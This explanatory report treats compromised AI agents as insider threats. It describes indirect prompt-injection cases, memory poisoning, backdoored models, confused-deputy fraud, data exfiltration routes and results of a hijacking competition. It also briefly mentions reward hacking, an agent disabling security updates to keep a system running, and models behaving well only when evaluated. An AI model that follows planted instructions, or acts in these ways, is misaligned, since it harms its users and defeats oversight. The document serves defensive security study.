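# Compromised AI Agents as Insider Threats: Hijacking, Poisoning and Backdoors

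## What is a compromised AI agent, and why is it called an insider?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A chatbot asked about an unpaid invoice writes an answer, whereas an agent may search a mailbox, open the accounts, find the invoice and write to the supplier. To do this, it needs access to the mailbox and the accounts, which the organisation deploying it grants in advance.

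A compromised agent serves an adversary's ends, in some or all situations, while keeping its legitimate access. If the agent already has access to a mailbox, for example, the adversary does not have to break into it. Security specialists have long used the term "insider threat" for the risk that a person with legitimate access harms the organisation through that access, knowingly or not. Whether the term suits software depends on which kind of human insider one has in mind.

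### The parts of an agent

An AI office assistant might read one employee's mail and files, draft replies and arrange meetings. Its model chooses each step but can only take in and produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions. The harness gives the model standing instructions and the employee's request. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a mail search, the harness runs the tool and returns the results as text, and the model chooses the next step. The harness also stores notes in a memory for later sessions, holds the credentials (secret keys or tokens) that identify the assistant to the mail server, and applies approval rules, such as requiring the employee to confirm any message to an address outside the company.

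Sources divide an AI agent into different components, but the differences matter little. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six: the model, a planning module, memory, the tool layer, an interface to other agents, and the underlying infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries jointly wrote and published in May 2026, lists the model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and includes permissions among the agent's key attributes.

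Tool results usually return to the model without any mark of how far to trust them, as Chu points out, so the body of a stranger's email and the employee's own request end up in the same stream of text. An agent's "memory" covers the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store that persists indefinitely, and habits of tool use that sit in prompt templates or in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output). An assistant that still avoids Monday meetings a month after the employee asked it to is using the long-term store.

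An agent instance is one deployed copy of an agent, with its own memory, settings, credentials and tasks. A firm with 400 employees might run 400 instances of the office assistant on a single model. A malicious email to the receptionist's assistant affects only that instance, but a change to the shared model could affect all 400. The damage also depends on what the instance can access. The receptionist's and finance director's assistants might respond similarly to the same email, but only the finance director's can reach the payroll files.

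### Hijacking, poisoning and backdoors

Adversaries compromise agents in three main ways, which differ in what they alter, when they alter it and how long the change lasts.

| | What the adversary alters | When | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The instructions that a running agent follows | While the agent is at work | Usually until the task or session ends |
| Poisoning | Data that the agent learns from or stores | During training, or in an earlier session | Until someone removes the data, or replaces a model that has learnt from it |
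| Backdoor | The agent's behaviour under one particular condition, the trigger | Before the trigger appears, often before deployment | Until someone removes or replaces the altered part, however long the trigger stays away |

In hijacking, the adversary's instructions often sit in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of phishing emails whose text induces a mail-reading agent to download malicious software. Chu describes a case in which an employee asks an agent to summarise an email thread, and a false instruction inside one of the emails leads the agent to also forward the thread to all her contacts. The attack doesn't change the agent's model or settings, so if the harness has stored nothing from the episode, the next session starts without the false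 instruction.

Poisoning leaves corrupted data in the system. The six agencies are referring to training data, whose corruption degrades or biases an agent's decisions. After deployment, an adversary can also corrupt the agent's long-term memory or the documents it searches for answers. The corrupt entry need not look like an instruction, and could simply be a false statement that a supplier has changed banks.

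A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Chu gives the example of a hypothetical AI financial adviser. An adversary in the supply chain fine-tunes the agent's model (trains it further) on data that contains a particular marker. The agent gives sound advice in tests, where the marker is absent, but starts to favour certain securities in production, where its standing instructions contain the marker. No single recommendation is badly wrong, but the harm builds up over thousands of conversations.

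Chu also sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm. Some cause harm within the same call to the model, some later in the same session, and some in a future session through persistent memory. The last group is not tied to a session. In these attacks, either a payload lies dormant in the model's weights or a supplied component, or there is no payload and biased material gradually shifts the agent's behaviour. Delay is different from duration, but the two are related because an attack that takes effect after six weeks must be stored somewhere that lasts at least that long.

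A single attack can belong to more than one of these categories. Poisoned training data can create a backdoor, as in the case of the financial adviser. A hijack can also plant a poisoned memory. In another of Chu's constructed cases, a help-desk agent receives a complaint about a missing refund with a PDF attached. The PDF contains an instruction in microscopic print to memorise a rule that refunds above $500 for a certain customer need no verification. The agent stores the rule and answers the complaint normally. Six weeks later, in a different session, the agent retrieves the rule as relevant background and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs of the two sessions show only a routine complaint and a routine refund.

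That attack begins as a hijack and continues as poisoning. It is also close to a backdoor, since the rule does nothing until the right customer asks for money. Chu reserves the "dormant" class for payloads in weights or supplied components, yet also describes AgentPoison, an attack by other researchers on agents' memories and document stores, as a backdoor. Defining a backdoor by its trigger, regardless of which part of the agent holds the hidden behaviour, covers both. The location still matters for cleanup, because closing the session ends a hijack but leaves the refund rule in memory, and wiping the memory does not repair altered weights.

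### Which human insider does it resemble?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat as the possibility that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. Intentional insiders act from grievance or for gain. Some unintentional insiders are negligent, which means they know the rules but ignore them, like an employee who lets a stranger follow her through a secure door. Others cause harm by accident. CISA also includes collusive insiders, who work with an outside party, and third parties such as contractors. Its *Insider Threats 101* (2024) gives a shorter definition that covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts.

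Practitioners often split insiders into malicious, negligent and compromised, as Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust does in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). Packt's *The three types of insider threats*, part of a book on security programmes, describes compromised insiders as trusted people whom an outsider has deceived, for example by phishing, and may now be impersonating. CISA has no separate class for them. It classes an employee who opens an infected attachment as an accidental threat, along with one who mistypes an address.

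*Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), by the CERT Division, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives the fullest account of this kind of insider. It examines 110 cases in which insiders caused harm without malicious intent. In 44 of them, an outsider gained entry through phishing or other social engineering, then used either malicious software (23 cases) or the victim's own credentials. Fifteen of the 44 were single-stage incidents, and in the rest the first deception opened the way to further steps. The cases came from public reports, which organisations are reluctant to make, so they can't be used to estimate how common such incidents are. They do show a recurring sequence in which an outsider's message deceives a trusted person who means no harm, and the outsider then uses that person's access to cause damage.

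A hijacked office assistant fits this sequence well. It has authorised access and no grievance, and the attack arrives in a message. "Negligent" describes it poorly, at least in CISA's sense of knowing a policy and choosing to ignore it (though the people who gave it more access than it needed may have been negligent). It differs from a phished employee in one respect. The employee typically gives the attacker a password or access to her computer, and the attacker does the rest, whereas a hijacked agent performs the harmful steps itself, with its own credentials, so the attacker doesn't need to steal them. When an attacker does steal an agent's token and acts in its name, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat that separately, as identity spoofing, and the agent may be working exactly as before.

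Backdoored agents fit less well, because they can arrive with the hidden behaviour already in place. Such an agent is closer to a recruit whom a rival has placed in the firm than to an employee who clicked on a malicious link. *Insider threat*, a survey of January 2019 to April 2020 by the European Union's cyber security agency (ENISA), includes a closer category, "inside agents" who steal information on behalf of outsiders. It also notes that attackers sometimes recruit people who do not realise what they are part of.

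Read literally, these definitions of an insider cover only people, but their other conditions, authorised access and harm that comes through it, can also apply to an AI agent. The CERT Division's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), for example, refers to an "individual" with authorised access who may act "either maliciously or unintentionally". The definitions dropped malice as a requirement years ago, so nobody has to settle whether an agent intends anything. The analogy is weaker as a guide to prevention, because much of what insider programmes watch for in staff, such as stress or a bitter departure, has no counterpart in software.

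### How the agencies use the term

The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, apply the term to agents directly. After describing prompt injection and data poisoning, they write that a malicious actor can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, using its legitimate access to extract data, disable defences or facilitate attacks "while appearing to function normally". They cite no incident there, but an earlier hypothetical scenario illustrates the threat. A company lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent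 performed every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less.

A compromised agent may appear normal, but the definition should not require it to, even though the agencies' wording could be read that way. If a clumsy hijack makes the office assistant abandon its work and send nonsense to the whole department, the employee will notice within minutes, but the assistant is still compromised.

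Usage of the term "insider" has not settled, even within CISA. The agency helped write the May guidance, then published a revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026. The revision's new material on AI, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, not agents as insiders. SecureWorld called this a gap and quoted Rex Booth, head of information security at SailPoint, who would count machine accounts and AI agents as insiders alongside contractors and vendors. SailPoint sells identity security, so Booth has a commercial reason to want a wider category, but he makes a fair argument that once someone or something is using valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. ENISA made much the same observation about human insiders in 2020.

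### The other "AI insider"

People also use "AI insider" for an agent that works against its organisation because of how its developers trained it, with no outsider involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. That agent does harm through legitimate access, although nobody has compromised it. Chu records an attacker's position for each threat in the survey and enters "None" for two of them, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. In reward hacking, a model maximises its measured reward by unintended means. In goal misgeneralisation, a goal that worked well in training leads the agent to act in unintended ways in deployment.

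Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider a more drastic version that they call AI self-attacks, where an advanced system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. Their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, draws on more than 20 specialists in industry, government and civil society, who ranked work on threat models for these attacks fifth for cost-effectiveness.

An agent counts as compromised only if an adversary has turned it, so the uptime agent does not qualify, however much trouble it causes. The distinction is useful even though tight limits on access help against both problems. An adversary changes an agent through some route, which defenders can look for and close, and will then try another. A training fault has no such route and may recur in every instance of the model without anyone's help. The six agencies also discuss misalignment and deceptive behaviour under separate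 headings from malicious exploitation.

The two can be hard to tell apart in a particular case. A model with a planted backdoor behaves well in tests and badly later, but so might a model that learnt in training to behave well only under evaluation. Chu describes drift, in which an agent's long-term memory slowly fills with material from biased sources until its goals shift, though no single entry is responsible. The agent could have come across this material by chance, or a patient adversary could have supplied it, and the agent's behaviour alone might not show which.

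## Why do perimeter defences not stop a compromised agent?

Perimeter defences separate a trusted internal network from the outside by checking where a request comes from, who sent it, and whether it carries anything already known to be harmful. A firewall compares each connection with rules about addresses and about which side opened it. A remote-access gateway requires a password or certificate, and a malware scanner compares incoming files with known malicious code.

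Perimeter defences also assume that anyone who has passed the checks can be trusted from then on. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), NIST, the US government's standards institute, compares this to an airport where passengers pass through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted equally. NIST writes that perimeter firewalls help to block attackers from the internet but are less useful against attacks from inside the network. A compromised agent is already inside, with access its owner granted, and the adversary has changed only what it does next.

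### Following one payment

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker uses a minor tool to turn an agent's privileges to fraud. The scenario gives the outcome without going through each control, but a plausible case is easy to construct. Suppose the tool converts scanned invoices to text. A furniture supplier sends a genuine invoice for $40,000, and the compromised tool adds a line to the text saying that the supplier has changed banks and the contract needs updating before payment. The agent replaces the account number in the contract and approves the payment, which goes to the attacker.

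The firewall lets the tool's output in because the agent opened the connection itself, to a service the company had approved. If the agent and the finance system both run on the internal network, the agent's request may never cross the firewall. If the finance system is a cloud service, its address is on the firewall's permitted list.

A compromised agent logs in with a genuine, unexpired token that was issued to it. The login might also require a human approver to confirm on a phone. NIST notes that software agents may face weaker requirements, such as a single secret key, but stricter identity checks would not stop the agent, because it would pass them just as easily.

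The finance system then checks whether this account has permission to edit payment details and approve $40,000. It does, because the company granted both rights at deployment. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a valid token proves that a request comes from known software, but not that the operation suits the current task or recipient.

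A permission check could look at the payee too, but common software for building agents leaves that to the customer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in a call, such as the account number, against a policy before running it. He then gave LangChain a fixed model output that switched a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The toolkit's default code made the change, on a mock payment system, because the tool existed and the account number was well formed. The same call failed once he added a check against a list of verified accounts. In a separate replica of a payment assistant, two low-cost models each attempted a fraudulent payout in all ten trials, and the check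 blocked every attempt.

Mellafe Zuvic works alone and was testing a control he had built himself, and a company may well add its own checks. The finding about defaults is more reliable, since anyone can verify it by reading the same code.

The malware scanner finds nothing in the procurement case because the attack reaches the company as a sentence and an account number. The tool's own code may be malicious, but the company's scanner can't reach it if it runs on the supplier's servers. The data-loss filter searches outgoing traffic for things like customer records, and it finds nothing because this payment sends out the same kinds of data as every other payment. The audit log accurately records that the procurement agent changed an account number and approved an invoice, but it would contain the same entries after a genuine change of bank. An investigator could trace the cause only if the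 company had also kept the tool's output.

The table compares the agent with three other culprits who want the same $40,000, assuming that the finance system sits on the internal network.

| Control | Intruder without credentials | Thief with the agent's token | Dishonest employee in procurement | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Blocks: an outside address opens the connection | Blocks, unless the thief already controls a machine inside | Passes: the employee's computer is inside | Passes: the agent is inside and opened the connection to the tool |
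| Login | Blocks: no valid credential | Passes, unless the token works only from the agent's machine | Passes: own password and phone | Passes: own token |
| Permission check | Blocks: no account, so no rights | Passes: the token carries the agent's rights | Passes if the job includes payments | Passes: the job includes payments |
| Malware scan | May block the software used to break in | Usually finds nothing: the token is enough | Finds nothing: ordinary office software | Finds nothing: text and an account number |
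| Data-loss filter | Has no payment to inspect | Finds nothing: ordinary payment data | Finds nothing: ordinary payment data | Finds nothing: ordinary payment data |
| Audit log | Records failed attempts from a strange address | Records the agent's name, perhaps with an unfamiliar address or hour | Records the employee's name | Records the agent's name, with its usual address and tools |

When a thief uses an agent's stolen token, the log names the agent, just as it does when the agent itself is compromised. But *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, describes the thief as replaying the credential from a different context. Defenders can therefore tie a token to one machine or refuse it from an unfamiliar address. A compromised agent passes both checks because it uses the right token from the right machine and address.

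The columns for the employee and the agent barely differ, which is the best argument for calling the agent an insider. Requiring someone to phone the supplier before accepting new bank details would stop both, but that is an accounting control, not a network one.

### The confused deputy

The agencies call their procurement case a confused deputy, a term much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored these in a file in the directory SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's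 billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Each check worked as intended. The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. Making it refuse certain names would not have solved the problem, because somebody might have a legitimate reason to write to SYSX, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some of their applications soon needed more than two.

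Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for her own output file. She would have no capability for BILL, so she could not send the output there.

The procurement agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company authorises it to make payments, but it takes the account number from the text of an invoice. The finance system checks the agent's authority but does not check whether the person who chose the account number had any authority.

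Checking the person behind the request as well would help in some cases. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one where the agent is permitted to access a resource but the user is not. Its example is an employee with no access to the personnel database who asks an agent that does have access for everyone's salary. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which someone outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A system that compared each request with the requester's own rights could refuse to disclose the salaries or delete the logs.

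The invoice passes that comparison. Suppose the finance manager told the agent to process the day's invoices. She and the agent are both allowed to pay suppliers, so both pairs are in *R* and the payment satisfies the rule. The attacker never logged in to the finance system or sent it a request, and so appears in neither pair. Better identity checks can't close this gap, because they only check whoever makes the request, and the attacker only wrote something that the agent read.

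Even a narrow limit set by the user can be lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent delegates the payment to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service receives a valid credential. The service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that the request originated in an email.

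The confused deputy problem is harder to fix in language models. Hardy's engineers could rewrite the compiler so that it always declared which authority it was using. But an agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, as Surapani and colleagues note, and the hostile request arrives inside a document rather than as an explicit command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, describes an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data.

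### What zero trust changes

Zero trust drops the assumption that everything inside the network is safe. In NIST's design, a decision component evaluates each request for a resource using factors such as the requester's identity, the condition of the device, the time and recent behaviour. An enforcement component then opens or refuses the connection. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to another, and each person or program gets only the rights its work requires.

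These measures would help the procurement company, whose agent could then reach the finance system and the contracts but not payroll. Checking permissions at each request would also help in another of the six agencies' scenarios, where an attacker compromises one of a support agent's components and the agent keeps using the permissions it received at start-up. But the procurement agent is authorised to request the $40,000 payment, so the request would pass the check every time.

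NIST acknowledges this limit for human accounts. An attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database. NIST also gives a warning that applies to agents, though it is discussing automated systems that help run network security. An attacker who can interact with such a system might trick it into performing a task that the attacker is not authorised to perform.

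Zero trust policies, as NIST describes them, can consider departures from normal behaviour as well as identity, so they might well flag a payment to an unfamiliar account and catch a clumsy fraud. But a procurement agent routinely handles new suppliers and changed bank details, so a behavioural rule has to pick out one bad change among many good ones. A rule that only verified accounts may receive money would be a stronger safeguard, and zero trust allows for one, but the company still has to write it.

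### Is this only an old access problem?

In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Adenike Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. She is an executive at the security company Mimecast, so she has products to sell, but there is plenty of support for her argument. In the procurement scenario, people granted the broad access and failed to review it. A post sponsored by the training company QA on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, describes agents that often run with the same permissions as the employee using them, so any excess in the employee's access passes to the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that the confused deputy is not specific to AI, but finds that agents built on language models are particularly susceptible to it.

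Even if the company removes every right the agent does not need, the agent still has to pay suppliers and read invoices from outside the company. How much the risk changes depends on what the agent replaced. A clerk with the same rights can also be fooled by a false statement in an invoice, so replacing her with an agent keeps an existing weakness and perhaps enlarges it. A conventional payment script takes an amount and an account number from fixed fields and ignores any text around them. An agent that replaces the script inherits its access, but attackers can also manipulate the agent through that text.

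Cosgrove is right to start with access, but tidying it up would not be enough. IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk* (2026) leaves open whether agents bring a new risk or more of a known one. Ram Bala of Santa Clara University told the publication that agents are "very different computing systems" and need a different approach to security.

### Where the comparison with staff misleads

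Another objection is that "insider" is the wrong word for this risk, even though the risk is serious. According to the post on ISACA's site, traditional insider programmes assumed a human with a known identity, observable habits, clear accountability and some definable intent. A clerk considering a $40,000 fraud has to weigh the money against her job and the chance of prosecution. The company can't deter an agent this way, because the agent gains nothing from the fraud and has no job to lose, but it can still deter the attacker if it can find him.

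Bribing a clerk compromises one person, but if a company runs 50 instances of its procurement agent with the same invoice tool, a compromised tool can feed false text to all 50 on the same morning. An agent can also process one invoice for the attacker and handle the ones before and after it correctly, so an annual review of who is trustworthy would find very little.

These points count heavily against running agents through a programme designed for staff, but much less against controls that never depended on motive. A second approval for large payments works whether the first approver is corrupt, careless or hijacked, if the second approver is independent. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Several agents would add little protection if they all relied on the same compromised invoice tool,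 because each would read the same false line.

### What the perimeter can still do

Firewalls and logins still keep out the intruder in the table's first column, who could otherwise get in without using an agent. A malware scanner may catch malicious software that a hijacked agent tries to download. Barriers inside the network limit how far the damage spreads. The six agencies advise organisations to put high-risk agents in separate domains and to deny agents write access to logs. Without that access, the procurement agent could not erase the record of what it did.

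Egress control, a limit on where a system may send data or requests, is the most useful of these controls because it works even if nobody knows whether the agent is compromised. The procurement agent needs to reach only the finance system, the contract store, the mail server and the invoice tool. If the network blocks every other destination, the agent cannot upload contracts to an unknown server or download a program from one, even if the model follows an instruction to try. The agencies also recommend human approval for network egress where a mistake could cause serious harm, and data-loss controls tuned to how agents behave.

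A compromised agent can send data out through destinations the perimeter permits. The compromised invoice tool is one of them, so the agent could send the contracts to the attacker by passing them to the tool as input. The agencies warn that compromised agents could use tools to take data out stealthily. The mail server is another permitted destination, and it will deliver to any address unless the company restricts recipients. Defenders often cannot inspect the contents of the traffic. NIST expects that some network traffic, possibly most of it, will be opaque to common analysis tools, which leaves defenders with details such as source and destination.

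Egress control does not stop the $40,000 payment either, because the money leaves through the finance system and a bank, which are both permitted. The equivalent control for money is a list of accounts that the finance system will pay, like the one in Mellafe Zuvic's test. He insists that the model must have no influence over the list. For example, the procurement agent can change contracts, so if the finance system takes its approved accounts from them, the agent can add the attacker's account and then pay it.

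## How can outsiders hijack an agent through what it reads?

Someone with no account at a company can usually still put text in front of its agents, for example by emailing its AI office assistant or publishing a web page that the assistant might open. An indirect prompt injection requires no other access.

People often confuse indirect prompt injection, where the user is the victim, with jailbreaking, where the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem.

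### From an email to a tool call

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a marketing email that the attacker wrote and a message about a contract deadline.

The assistant first fetches the messages. This step is normal, since an assistant that refused to read mail from strangers would be of little use.

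The messages then join the standing instructions and the user's request in a single stream of text. The harness can label where an email begins and ends, but the labels are also text, so attackers can imitate them.

An AI assistant is summarizing a user's inbox, which includes a message about a deadline and a marketing email. The marketing email contains instructions to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model follows them, it produces a request for the mail tool in the same form as any other. The harness runs the request with the assistant's credentials, and the mail server accepts it because the assistant is allowed to mark messages as read. The summary omits the message, and the user misses the deadline.

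The false summary matters as much as the tool call because most users look only at an agent's final reply. They could often check the tool call logs too, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### Why there is no fix like the one for SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

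David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who described language models as inherently confusable deputies, argues that the comparison misleads people about the remedy. A database has one process for running commands and another for storing data, so a programmer can keep commands and data separate. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and nothing in the model's workings makes the recruiter's sentence a command and the applicant's data.

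Developers can train a model to prioritise its user's instructions, mark outside content as data, or scan that content for attacks. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. These defences make attacks harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the task.

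His argument is about the model, so it doesn't rule out protecting an agent by keeping untrusted text away from the component that chooses its actions. It also covers only instructions. The tampered invoice in the procurement case contained a false statement about a supplier's bank account, and a model that ignored every instruction in its data could still act on that statement.

### The three conditions for data theft

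Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data to the outside. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by fetching the private data and sending it out.

The last condition covers much more than sending email. If an agent can load an image from a web address, it can put stolen text in the address, which sends the text to whoever runs that website. A link containing stolen text also sends it when the user clicks.

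EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions in a widely used product. Copilot works with an organisation's mail and documents, so it had access to private data, and it also took in content from outside. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, notes that the attack could take data out without any action by the user, so advice about not clicking on suspicious links would have been useless. The flaw shows that such a theft was possible, but not whether criminals have carried one out.

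Willison has collected dozens of similar demonstrations against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This fix, a form of egress control, protects only the vendor's own product. Users can recreate the three conditions by connecting tools from different suppliers, and sometimes a single tool meets all three. GitHub's official connector for agents, for example, could read public posts written by anyone, open private code and publish changes.

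Willison advises against combining the three conditions at all. That suits an agent that summarises web pages, which doesn't need the company's files. But an office assistant that reads mail, searches documents and sends replies meets all three conditions in its ordinary work, so somebody has to restrict one of them without removing it. The rule also covers only theft, and so doesn't address cases like the assistant that hid the contract deadline without sending anything to anyone.

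### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The deadline scenario comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or roughly 3.2%, succeeded.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as a mailbox or a shop's order system. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's request, where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action the attacker was trying to cause. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, such as adding a backdoor to code while fixing a bug, because an unrelated action would stand out.

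The rules also required attackers to deceive the user. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model found no sign of the attack in the agent's final reply. Seven scenarios used only the action check, and two used only the reply check.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because they count only the cases where the agent's reply also passed the concealment check. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the check in about 53% of those cases. In the other cases, the damage was done but the user had some chance of noticing.

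Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from transcripts of real work, may have looked more like the models' safety training data.

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who has an attack that works on a strong model therefore doesn't need to know which model a company uses.

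A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more. Results in 2025 from an earlier competition with 22 models supported the same conclusion.

#### How far the results carry over

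The contest gave attackers advantages they would rarely have outside it. They saw the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call to aim for. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters, and disabled thinking (where a model works through a problem before answering) for all but three models. When the organisers later tested Kimi K2 both ways, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without.

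For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, which seems too strong. The rates are averages over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a skilled attacker would do better. The concealment rule also excluded attacks that did the harm but left a clue. Attackers had only one turn, so the contest did not measure what someone could achieve by sending a second email based on the reply to the first.

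The contest had close ties to the companies it tested. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the contest, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and shared the full data with government institutes in Britain and the United States, which makes favouritism less likely.

### What does a rate of 0.5% mean?

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200).

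Real attempts are not independent, which can greatly change the chance that at least one succeeds. If attempts succeed 5% of the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine, the average success rate is still 0.5%. But 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only about a 10% chance of producing any success, because success is almost certain on the vulnerable task and impossible on the others.

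Results for Opus 4.5 show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten tries and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, those rates would be about 38% and 99%.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can reword it, so later attempts are better than the first. An attack that works on one copy of the office assistant will probably work on many others, because they run on the same model. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

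The meaning of a rate also depends on what the testers count. These are all results for Opus 4.5.

| What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% succeeded |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model there | 2.5% succeeded |
| Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| One strong attack on the other benchmark | 4.7% succeeded |
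| Up to 100 strong attacks on the other benchmark | 63% succeeded |

Anyone comparing two products needs to know which of these figures a vendor is quoting and, just as importantly, the setting in which the agent was tested. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts to attack a coding agent failed. Against an agent operating a graphical interface with thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

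An average can also hide the outcomes that matter most. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested whether an agent could be hijacked into doing five harmful tasks. These ranged from sending an innocuous email to emailing a user's largest files to a stranger, deleting them and demanding a ransom. On average, 57% of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Attacks that made the agent download and run a malicious script were dangerous and often succeeded. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have reached almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

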